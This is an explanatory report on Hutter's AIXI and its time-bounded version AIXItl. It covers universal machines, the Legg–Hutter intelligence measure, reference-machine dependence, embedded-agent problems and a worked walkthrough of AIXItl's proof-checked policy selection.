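# Does general intelligence require universality within a time limit? AIXItl and the limits of human thought

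## What is the difference between a general mind and a universal machine?

A universal machine is one that can carry out any program, given enough time and memory. General intelligence, in ordinary use, is the ability to learn many unrelated kinds of task and do them well. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both describe something that is not limited to one job.

A general mind and a universal machine are especially easy to confuse in the case of people, because a person with pencil and paper is a universal machine. A patient clerk with enough paper and a list of instructions can carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, without knowing anything about the subject. The program might forecast the weather or play chess at champion strength. It might even be AIXItl, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that picks, at every decision, among programs up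 to a given length and running time.

But the clerk would take too long at most of these tasks to be useful. A forecast for tomorrow is worthless if the arithmetic takes a thousand years. One could conclude that speed is a side issue and the clerk's mind is already as general as a mind can be, or that generality means doing well within a time limit, in which case the ability to follow any program doesn't count for much.

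### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1936) asked what such a person can work out by following rules. Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that Turing first looked at how people calculate and then showed that a machine could do it the same way.

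Turing's clerk writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper. The sheet's two dimensions are only a convenience, so Turing replaces it with a tape one square wide. The symbols and the clerk's "states of mind" are both finite in number, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, just as we can't tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. At each moment, the state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next. The clerk changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also enter another state of mind.

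This description doesn't require a human being. Turing's first example of such a machine has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. It prints a 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints a 1 and moves right, moves right again, then repeats.

Turing also imagines a clerk who does one step at each sitting, writes a note of instructions for the next step, then leaves and forgets the work. The note and the tape together hold everything the calculation needs, so the clerk does not have to understand or remember the job, and a different clerk could do each step.

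A finite table of rules defines each such machine, so one can write the table as a string of letters and put it on a tape. Turing designed a single machine that reads this string and does whatever the described machine would have done. It keeps a series of snapshots of the described machine, each recording the tape, the place on the tape and the current state. To make the next snapshot, it searches the string for the rule that fits the latest snapshot, applies the rule and copies out the full result. This is slow, because each step of the original machine takes the universal machine many steps, and more as the tape fills up. But the method works for every program, and the universal machine itself never has to grow. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website on Turing's work, explains that more laborious jobs need only more storage.

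Strictly, the universal machine is a person together with a supply of paper that never runs out. Turing allowed his machines only finitely many states because "human memory is necessarily limited", and a machine with finitely many states and no tape is not universal. Suppose somebody reads out a row of 0s and then a row of 1s, and asks whether the rows are equally long. A machine with a thousand states and no tape must get this wrong for some long rows. By the thousandth 0, two different counts have left it in the same state, so it will give the same answer for both, whatever row of 1s follows. With a tape, it could record the symbols and tick them off in pairs. A brain has vastly more than a thousand states, but the number is still finite, so the same argument applies.

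A laptop is in the same position. Turing said in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, that if any machine can do a job, the first computer can do it too, with enough extra storage.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, worried in a 2012 *Nature* forum that Turing's 1936 model of computation leaves out how living things respond to varied stimuli over long periods, and how their responses change what they meet next. The clerk in Turing's model has no deadline, and nothing outside the room changes while the clerk works.

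### Program length and running time

*Program length* is the number of bits needed to write a program down for some fixed reference machine, and *running time* is the number of steps the program takes. In Turing's code, the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s is a string of 47 letters from an alphabet of seven. At three bits a letter, its length is 141 bits, and it takes about 2,000 steps to print the first thousand digits.

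A short program can take an enormous amount of time to run. Turing's essay *Chess* (1953) gives a rule for perfect play that fits in a paragraph: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards, marking each position as a win, a draw or a loss. Max Newman, a mathematician who took part in the radio discussion, estimated that this routine would take an hour or two to write for the Manchester computer and billions of years to run.

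Newman was being generous. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) explains the estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves a side in a game, there are some 10^120 continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Direct division gives a figure closer to 10^106 years, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Hsu estimates that modern hardware is faster by a factor of about 10^8, which reduces the exponent by eight.

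A program can also be fast but extremely long. Jack Copeland, Turing's editor, recounts an example that Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956: a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every conversation that could occur in the time allowed. Each reply takes little computation, but the table is astronomically large.

Length also matters because an agent that does not know which program to use can try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. There are 2^l strings of l bits, which is 1,024 for l = 10, about a million for l = 20, and about 2.8 × 10^42 for the 141 bits of Turing's trivial machine.

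This growth appears in a classic result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, which Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, take as their starting point. It covers tasks where a solver can check whether an answer is right. For such tasks there is a universal solver U whose time on a problem x satisfies

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

where A is the best solver for that task, T_A(x) is the time A takes, and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. The factor depends on A and stays the same however hard x is, which sounds excellent until one puts numbers in. If A is 20 bits long and takes one second, the guarantee for U is about twelve days. If A is 40 bits long, the guarantee is about 35,000 years, and 40 bits is very little room for a useful program.

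Achille and Soatto conclude from this that if time doesn't matter, a solver doesn't need to learn anything, because brute force will eventually find the answer. They compare such systems to "savants", which find answers without learning reasoning strategies that transfer to other problems.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Researchers use a broader setting to cover the many tasks that are not questions with a checkable answer. An *agent* acts, and its *environment* returns an observation and a numerical reward. Each exchange is a *cycle*. A *policy* is a rule, usually a program, that maps the history so far to the next action.

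If someone eats lunch every day at one of two cafés, the choice of café is the action, the meal is the observation, and a mark out of ten for the meal is the reward. One policy is to try each café three times, then keep going to the one with the better average. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 otherwise. Hutter's AIXI, the uncomputable ideal on which AIXItl is based, is an agent in this sense.

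In the simplest version, the environment waits for as long as the agent takes to think. Most real environments don't wait, and an unfinished calculation is rarely useful. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of an algorithm that needs three seconds to solve a problem and usually gives its user nothing after two. A natural way to account for time is to allow the agent a fixed number of steps, t, in each cycle.

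### Simulation universality and bounded-time universality

Here, *simulation universality* means the ability to carry out any program given unlimited time and memory. Computer scientists call this Turing-completeness. Both the clerk with endless paper and Turing's machine have it.

*Bounded-time universality* and related terms have no settled definitions in the literature. Hall, writing about machines that learn, uses "universality" for a hypothetical level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, propose a measure of intelligence under limits of time and space. They build partly on Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which roughly means being the best program that a given machine can run. Both ideas are related to bounded-time universality, which in this report means an agent's ability to do at least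 as well, within a stated time per decision, as every rival program up to a stated length and running time.

For a given length l and time t, the rivals are all the policies that can be written in at most l bits and that take at most t steps per cycle. In the *strict form*, the agent must do at least as well as every rival while also taking at most t steps per cycle. In the *relaxed form*, the agent may take c × t steps per cycle, where c is a fixed *slowdown factor* that may depend on l but not on the environment or the number of cycles elapsed.

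The relaxed form becomes less demanding as c grows. With c = 2, it is nearly as demanding as the strict form. With c = 2^l, the agent has time to run every rival in turn, and the guarantee resembles Levin and Solomonoff's. AIXItl is at this high end of the range, which is why Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, describes it as needing "an unphysically large finite computer".

Suppose the clerk has an hour to choose a chess move. That is enough time to carry out a small program by hand. Turing played and lost a game this way in 1952, following his own chess rules with pencil and paper and taking over half an hour for each move, according to History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper*. But an hour is far too short for a strong program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million possible moves a second.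 A clerk who examined one a minute, nonstop, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of that work and about 1.4 million years to reproduce an hour of it. The clerk can carry out the program, so simulation universality is intact, but the clerk will not have a move when the hour is up. If l and t are large enough to include a program like Deep Blue's among the rivals, the clerk does not have bounded-time universality in the strict form.

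Given twelve billion times as long, the clerk could play exactly the same moves as this one rival, but only if somebody had handed over the right program. Bounded-time universality requires the agent to match every rival in environments it does not know beforehand. An agent that has to find the right program by trying them all is slowed by a factor of 2^l, on top of the slowdown from running each program by hand. Working faster, or using a faster computer, reduces only the time it takes to run each program.

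One can fairly object that an hour is arbitrary and that a difference in speed is only a difference of degree. But Newman said in 1952 that solving a problem means finding a way to do it "within a reasonable time", and Turing agreed that the time factor was the real technical difficulty. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who wrote in the same forum as Brooks, argues that differences in speed and memory become differences of kind when one considers which strategies a system can use. A fast machine can search by brute force, while a brain's signals are too slow for that, so it needs another strategy. He seems right about strategies, but this leaves open whether a slow system lacks generality or only speed. The definitions alone cannot settle that disagreement, though they make it precise, because anyone who claims bounded-time universality for a system has to specify l, t and c.

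### General intelligence in the everyday sense

Most people who talk about general intelligence have neither of these properties in mind. The preface to the essay collection *Artificial General Intelligence* calls the term "not a fully well-defined" one and loosely describes it as the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones that nobody anticipated when the system was made. In the 1952 discussion, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite similarly said that it is easy to build a machine that adjusts to one particular feature of its surroundings, but that people and animals can adjust to almost all of them. Success at a single hard task is weak evidence of this breadth. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observe in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that even chess reduces largely to brute-force search.

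Researchers disagree about whether this everyday generality has a threshold or only comes in degrees, most publicly Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who both work on AI. This generality also differs from the g factor of psychometrics, a statistical quantity that psychologists infer from the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

Simulation universality is too weak to capture what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that, "by reasonable standards", some artificial systems now have general intelligence. If simulation universality were the standard, this would need no argument, since any laptop with expandable storage would have met it decades ago. Turing's universal machine can be described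 in a few pages of rules, but it can do nothing until somebody writes a program on its tape, whereas a person who learns to sail, keep accounts and speak Portuguese has to come up with most of the equivalent program themselves.

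## How does AIXI define general intelligence?

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that needs no task-specific programming. It starts without knowing its environment, learns from the observations and rewards it gets, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. It has unlimited time and memory, so AIXI defines ideal behaviour, but nobody could build it.

A definition of general intelligence is useful because unlimited computing power doesn't determine what an intelligent agent should do. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to search for the answer.

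### How AIXI chooses an action

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment exactly. As in standard decision theory, it can then work through every possible course of action to the end and take the first step of the best one. Turing's rule for perfect chess works the same way.

AIXI extends the method to an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are all the programs that read the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

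This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates it with a typical intelligence test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

AIXI then discards every program that contradicts the history. A program survives only if, given AIXI's past actions, it would have returned exactly the observations and rewards that AIXI received. Among all policies, AIXI looks for the one with the highest weighted average of future reward over the surviving programs, and takes that policy's next action. As a formula:

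a_k = argmax_a max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

- k is the number of the current cycle, and a_k is the action AIXI takes in it.
- Σ_q is a sum over all environment programs q that fit the history so far.
- p is a policy that agrees with AIXI's past actions and takes action a now.
- V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q from cycle k up to a final cycle m.
- max_p picks the best such policy for a given action a, and argmax_a picks the action for which the result is highest.

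The formula scores the same policy p against all the surviving programs, because the agent doesn't know which of them is the real one. But p can react to what it observes, so learning can raise its score. The programs are deterministic, but together they can represent chance, since programs that output the same results for every past coin toss can output different results for the next one.

Hutter considers the final cycle m the only significant arbitrary choice in the design. For example, an agent that looks just one move ahead plays terrible chess if the reward comes at the end of the game.

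### A case with two environments

Suppose only two environments are possible. Program A is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and nothing for "right". Program B is 5 bits long and does the reverse. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32, so AIXI treats A as four times as likely as B. In a game of one cycle, the weighted reward is 1/8 for "left" and 1/32 for "right", so AIXI chooses "left".

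If the game is longer and the environment is really B, the first "left" gives no reward. A would have given a reward of 1, so AIXI discards A, leaving only B. From the second cycle on, AIXI goes right.

In a game of ten cycles, AIXI takes into account from the start that it will learn from the first reward whether it is in A or B. If it goes left first and then makes whichever move is rewarded, it collects 10 in A and 9 in B, for a weighted total of 10/8 + 9/32 = 49/32. If it goes right first, it collects 9 in A and 10 in B, for a total of 46/32. Left is still the better first move, but only by a small margin, because a wrong first move loses only one cycle's reward.

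The real AIXI considers infinitely many programs. One of them rewards "left" in the first five cycles and "right" after that. This program is still consistent with five rewards for "left", but it has less weight than A because it needs extra bits to specify the switch.

An agent can sometimes lower its total cost by trying an unknown option, even if that option is expected to cost more at first. An example from Hutter can be pictured as two buttons. Each has a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the agent wants to spend as little as possible. It presses the first button and pays 2. The second button costs 2.5 on average, so an agent that considers only the next press will never try it. But the second button has a one-in-four chance of costing 1, and the agent can always go back to the first. With four presses left, sticking to the first button costs 8, while trying the second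 costs 7.75 on average. An agent that plans four presses ahead, as AIXI can, will try the second button.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned the same weighting into a score for any agent. *Universal Intelligence* informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent's policy and Υ(π) is its score. The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1 for every environment. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, is the length of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine.

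The two environments above can serve as a small version of the test. The scores below are for a few simple policies over ten cycles, with a reward of 0.1 for each correct choice.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" first, then whatever pays (AIXI) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.153 |
| "Right" first, then whatever pays | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.144 |
| Always "left" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.125 |
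| Random choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Always "right" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.031 |

An agent that somehow knew the environment in advance would score 0.156, so learning costs AIXI very little here.

The full measure rewards breadth. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of what has followed each observation and action, usually takes the action with the best record, and tries a random one 10% of the time. This agent would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it scores higher overall because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

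AIXI chooses its actions to maximise a weighted sum of rewards, and an agent's score on the measure is that sum. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score, provided that the measure uses the same reference machine and counts rewards in the same way as AIXI does.

AIXI does not do well in every environment. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, "left" leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and "right" leads to 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it gets nothing in one of the two. AIXI has the best weighted average across environments, but an agent specialized for one environment can still beat it there.

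The measure also has no threshold that a system must reach to count as intelligent. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter wrote that intelligence is graded, with a smooth transition from crystals through viruses, plants and apes to humans. The best one could hope for was therefore to order systems by intelligence, and he wanted to find the largest element of that ordering. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI-style universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum.

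Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. In their version of the measure, distant rewards count for almost nothing, so a policy can follow a table of AIXI's choices for the first k cycles and ignore later ones. With ten possible combinations of observation and reward, a table for 20 cycles needs about 10^19 entries. Like Shannon and McCarthy's conversation machine, such a policy would do very well without working anything out, but somebody would have to know AIXI's choices to fill in the table.

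### Learning from few observations and computing quickly

Neither AIXI's formula nor the Legg–Hutter score includes computing time. Hutter separates *data efficiency* (learning from few observations) from *time efficiency* (computing quickly) and calls this separation one of the key insights behind the theory. He illustrates it with codebreaking.

In the RSA encryption method, the recipient publishes a number n, the product of two large secret primes. Anybody can use n to encrypt a message, and the recipient can use the primes to decrypt it quickly. An eavesdropper has to find the primes first, which takes a moment for n = 3,233 (53 × 61) and an extremely long time when n has hundreds of digits. But "factor n, then decrypt" is a very short program. Given n and the encrypted message, AIXI has only a few bits to learn, and it has unlimited computation for the factoring.

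The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is easy for AIXI for the same reason. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 140 trillion years. Once AIXI knows the distances and the task, it compares all the trips and gives the best one as its first answer. Hutter concedes that this is unacceptable as a practical solution and contributes nothing to solving the problem.

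Two agents with the same policy therefore get the same score, even if one answers in a second and the other in a thousand years, so a clerk with endless paper isn't penalized for being slow. Legg and Hutter say that intelligence involves learning as quickly as possible, and that eventually solving a problem by trying a vast number of answers may take little intelligence. But their score measures speed in cycles of interaction with the environment, so trial and error in the environment lowers the score, while any amount of trial and error inside the agent has no effect.

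One can defend this as a division of labour in which we first define what the agent should do, then work out how to do it with limited resources. Hutter claims to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". The RSA example suggests that much of the difficulty is in those questions.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed

Computing AIXI would require checking infinitely many programs, but even a single program can be an obstacle. Suppose we add to the two-environment case a third program, C, which is also 3 bits long and has run for a million steps without returning its first reward. If C will eventually reward "right", the total weight behind "right" is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, against 4/32 for "left", and AIXI should go right. If C will run forever without returning a reward, it adds no weight to either side and AIXI should go left. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine in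 every such case whether an answer will eventually come.

A computer can still approach AIXI in the limit. It could run the first thousand programs for a thousand steps each, note the best action, then run the first million for a million steps each, and so on. Hutter says that this procedure eventually finds the right action, but extremely slowly and without any sign that it has found it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI may be harder to compute than this unless one accepts actions very slightly worse than the best. For example, two equally good actions could keep switching rank in the estimates forever.

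### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine it is written for. On a different reference machine, A might take 5 bits and B 3, and AIXI would then go right first. For any two universal machines there is a translator, a program that lets one run the other's programs, so changing machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. This does little harm in pure prediction, because the predictor makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, however long the sequence is.

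In 2003 Hutter expected the same of AIXI, writing that it depends "(slightly)" on the machine. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that the dependence can be total. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer after every guess, an agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it may never correct a false belief about an action it hasn't tried.

Suppose the reference machine has a very short program for an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent goes left, but gives no reward ever again once the agent goes right. AIXI expects very little reward from going right, so it goes left, and nothing it observes there can disprove that expectation. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior* and construct one for every computable policy. They can choose the prior so that AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects an average reward above, say, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If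 the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will score 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2.

Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure. Scores also depend on the measure's reference machine, and for some choice of machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

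Another of AIXI's proven properties doesn't distinguish it from other policies. Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly its choices and punish all others.

These machines seem contrived, but they are hard to rule out because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine would still leave the choice of standard open, and it wouldn't exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with the 0.01 threshold needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also short when the dogma is simple, as "do nothing" is.

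A more promising reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, according to their current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp provably approaches the best possible average performance, whichever reference machine is used. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the performance standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best policy gets very little reward.

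*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) traces the result to a deeper mistake, that of treating software as a mind that steers a hardware body, which it says repeats Descartes' split between mind and matter. What software does depends on whatever interprets it, so in Bennett's view one can't call a program intelligent in itself. He instead treats thinking as something that happens in the environment, including on paper when somebody does a sum with a pen. His learner chooses the policy that rules out the least among those that fit its examples, and he proves that no other rule for choosing learns from fewer examples.

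Bennett's argument conflates the machine used to measure simplicity with the machine that runs the agent. AIXI's reference machine only measures simplicity, and a computer that approximated AIXI could use any reference machine, whatever its own hardware. Bennett's own optimum also holds only for a fixed "abstraction layer", roughly the set of statements that a given body or computer can express, and only if all tasks are equally likely. He therefore seems to have replaced one kind of relativity with another. It is easier to accept Leike and Hutter's more modest conclusion that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, whose claims hold once one has chosen a reference machine.

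### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also never part of the environment it tries to understand. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy or interrupt its thinking.

Real agents don't have this protection. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good. It can't learn from the experience, so it needs some built-in ability to look after itself, as animals have.

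AIXI also has a logical difficulty, because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. A world that contains AIXI therefore isn't among its hypotheses. If AIXI played a game against a copy of itself, it would have no correct hypothesis about its opponent.

The most direct remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment where the reward in each cycle repeats the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. A person would notice this almost immediately, but for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this pattern. This is a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict every deterministic environment.

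Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence goes much further. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this captures every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed in 2015. It adds a hypothetical device, a "reflective oracle", that answers questions about machines that can also consult the device. The agent and its environment are then equally hard to compute, and the agent can consider worlds that contain others like itself. A program can also approximate reflective AIXI, and its answers improve the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter say the serious limitation of reflective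 AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computing.

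## How does AIXItl work within limits on time and program length?

AIXItl does not assume unlimited computing power. In each cycle it chooses among policies that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle, and it uses mathematical proofs of up to l_P bits to determine which policies to accept.

Hutter ideally wanted an agent that uses t steps per cycle and matches every policy that does the same. He doubted that such an agent exists, so he allowed a constant slowdown factor. He first applied the limits to the environments that the agent considers. This failed, so AIXItl applies them to policies instead.

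### The time-limited mixture

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to average only over environment programs that are at most l bits long and compute each result within t steps. This average, called a *time-limited mixture*, covers about 2^l programs, none of which can run forever.

The agent then plans as AIXI does, by going through every possible sequence of future actions and results. If there are N sequences, this takes about N × 2^l × t steps. An agent that knew the right environment would need N × t steps to go through the same sequences. Not knowing the environment therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 2^l, however complicated the planning is.

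But the rival in this comparison is weak because it plans by brute force. In chess, with about 30 legal moves a side, one move each gives 900 sequences and three moves each give 729 million. A brute-force player that can check a billion sequences can therefore search only three moves ahead. Strong programs search further because they skip lines that can't matter and evaluate positions without playing them out. The mixture isn't guaranteed to match those programs. Hutter concludes that the agent would be practically useless at chess even if the factor of 2^l didn't matter, since a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

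The rules of chess are short and quick to apply, so they easily fit within the limits on environments. Choosing moves is the hard part, and the time-limited mixture doesn't make this easier for the agent. Other environments don't fit within the limits. Simulating a strong human opponent or the chemistry of large biological molecules may take far more than t steps.

The mixture works better for pure prediction. An agent predicting the next bit of a sequence needs to look only one step ahead, so it does hardly any planning. In this case, the mixture matches every predictor of at most l bits that takes at most t/2 steps, provided the predictor restarts its calculation in each cycle. Hutter doubts that any system of practical interest does so. A chess player who had to forget all previous analysis before each move would waste most of the available time.

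### Claims and valid approximations

An agent can avoid the planning problem by considering policies directly. It could run every program of up to l bits for t steps in each cycle and take the best action that any of them produces. If a brilliant chess program fits within these limits, the agent will run it, including any shortcuts it uses. Hutter compares this with typing monkeys, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. Recognising the best action is much harder than running the programs, and it must also be done in limited time.

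Ideally, AIXItl would judge each policy by its *true value*, the weighted total of future reward that AIXI uses. No program can compute this value in general, so AIXItl requires each policy p to output an estimate w, its *claim*, along with an action in every cycle. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest claim.

Choosing the program that claims the highest value would fail without a check on the claims, because a program that always goes left and outputs a claim of a trillion would be chosen every cycle. Accidental errors are also a problem. If a thousand programs estimate their own value and some estimates are too high, the highest is probably one of those.

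Agents that plan with a learned model of their environment face a similar danger. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) points out that such planning draws an agent towards the situations where its model is too optimistic. Accuracy in training gives limited protection. If the model's error in training is at most η, its error in an environment of complexity K can be of order κ × η × 2^K, where κ measures how much more often the agent meets certain situations than it did in training. For K = 20 and κ = 10, that is about ten million times η.

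AIXItl relies on proof instead of measured accuracy. It considers only policies that provably never claim more than their true value. Hutter calls such a policy a *valid approximation*. Formally, p is valid if, for every cycle k and every possible history up to k,

w_k ≤ Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

The right-hand side is p's true value, in the same notation as AIXI's formula. A valid policy can understate its value but never overstate it. A policy that always claims a value of 0 is valid, but AIXItl won't select it once any other policy claims a positive value.

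A program can stay below a number that nobody can compute because the right-hand side is a sum of terms that are never negative, as long as rewards are never negative, so any part of the sum is a safe lower bound. Take the two environment programs from the earlier example, A (3 bits, rewards "left") and B (5 bits, rewards "right"), together with a third program, C, which has run for a million steps without returning a reward. In a game of one cycle, a policy that goes left can output 1/8 as its claimed value by counting only A. If C later rewards "left", the true value is higher than the claim, so the claim is still a valid lower bound.

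This is also why the formula doesn't divide by the total of the weights. If it did, each newly found program that fitted the history but gave no reward would lower the average, and a previously safe claim could become too high.

A policy given more time can include more environment programs and raise its claim. Hutter argues that, with enough time, claims from valid policies can get as close as one likes to the best possible value. A policy can sometimes save time by reasoning about an environment program instead of running it. For example, an environment may use a short, slow program to compute the digits of π. If a policy contains a longer, faster program and a proof that both give the same digits, it can run the faster one and still count the large weight of the short one.

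### The AIXItl algorithm

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives the algorithm in nine steps:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a correct proof that some program p is a valid approximation. Keep every p that has such a proof.
2. Discard every p longer than l bits.
3. Put a time limit on each remaining p. If it has not produced an action and a claim after t steps, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
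4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining p on the history so far.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Take that program's action.
8. Receive an observation and a reward from the environment.
9. Start the next cycle and go back to step 5.

AIXItl carries out the first three steps only once, before it acts in its environment. The search for proofs requires no insight. In a formal logic system, a proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A machine can check this line by line, so it can go through all the strings, nearly all of which are gibberish, and keep the few that pass.

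In step 5, each program continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle and keeps its own working notes. A chess program can therefore build on its earlier analysis even if AIXItl has never used one of its moves. The history it receives contains the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from those the program would have taken. Hutter's design keeps programs that would have acted differently in the past, because a program that would have opened a game differently may still be the best one for the endgame.

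AIXItl follows one program in each cycle and can switch to another in the next. It does not combine the programs' actions or take a majority vote.

### One cycle with four programs

Suppose again that A and B are the only possible environments, that the game lasts ten cycles, and that each correct choice gives a reward of 1. AIXI would go left first and then make whichever choice gives a reward. This policy has a true value of 49/32. AIXItl has a time limit of t = 1,000 steps and starts with four programs, all short enough to meet the length limit.

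| Program | Policy | True value | Claim in cycle 1 | What AIXItl does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Always "right" | 10/32 | 320/32 | Discards it during setup |
| P2 | "Left" first, then whatever pays | 49/32 | 49/32, after 5,000 steps | Stops it and sets its claim to 0 |
| P3 | "Left" first, then whatever pays | 49/32 | 40/32 | Runs it |
| P4 | "Right" first, then whatever pays | 46/32 | 46/32 | Runs it and takes its action |

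P1's claim is false, so a sound logic system cannot prove that P1 is valid. P2 is valid and has the best policy, but it is too slow. P3 follows the same policy as P2 and saves time by evaluating only environment A, where it would collect ten rewards with a weight of 1/8. Its claim of 40/32 is therefore valid but below the policy's full value. P4 has a slightly worse policy but claims that policy's full value.

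AIXItl takes P4's action and goes right, although AIXI would go left. If the environment is A, AIXItl gets no reward in the first cycle. P3 and P4 both go left after that, so AIXItl collects the other nine rewards whether it follows P3 or P4. If t were 5,000, P2 would have finished in time and AIXItl would have gone left from the start.

AIXItl loses only 3/32 of weighted reward through this mistake, but such losses have no general limit. If P4's true value and claim had both been 41/32, AIXItl would still have selected it over P3.

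### The optimality theorem

Hutter's theorem compares policies by their claims. He calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's claim is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and after every possible history. Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. In the example, P4 has the higher claim in the first cycle, but P3 could have the higher one after some histories.

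Let p be any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle, and suppose there is a proof of at most l_P bits that p is a valid approximation. By the theorem, AIXItl is then effectively more or equally intelligent than p. AIXItl depends on l, t and l_P but not on p, so the result holds for the same agent and all such programs.

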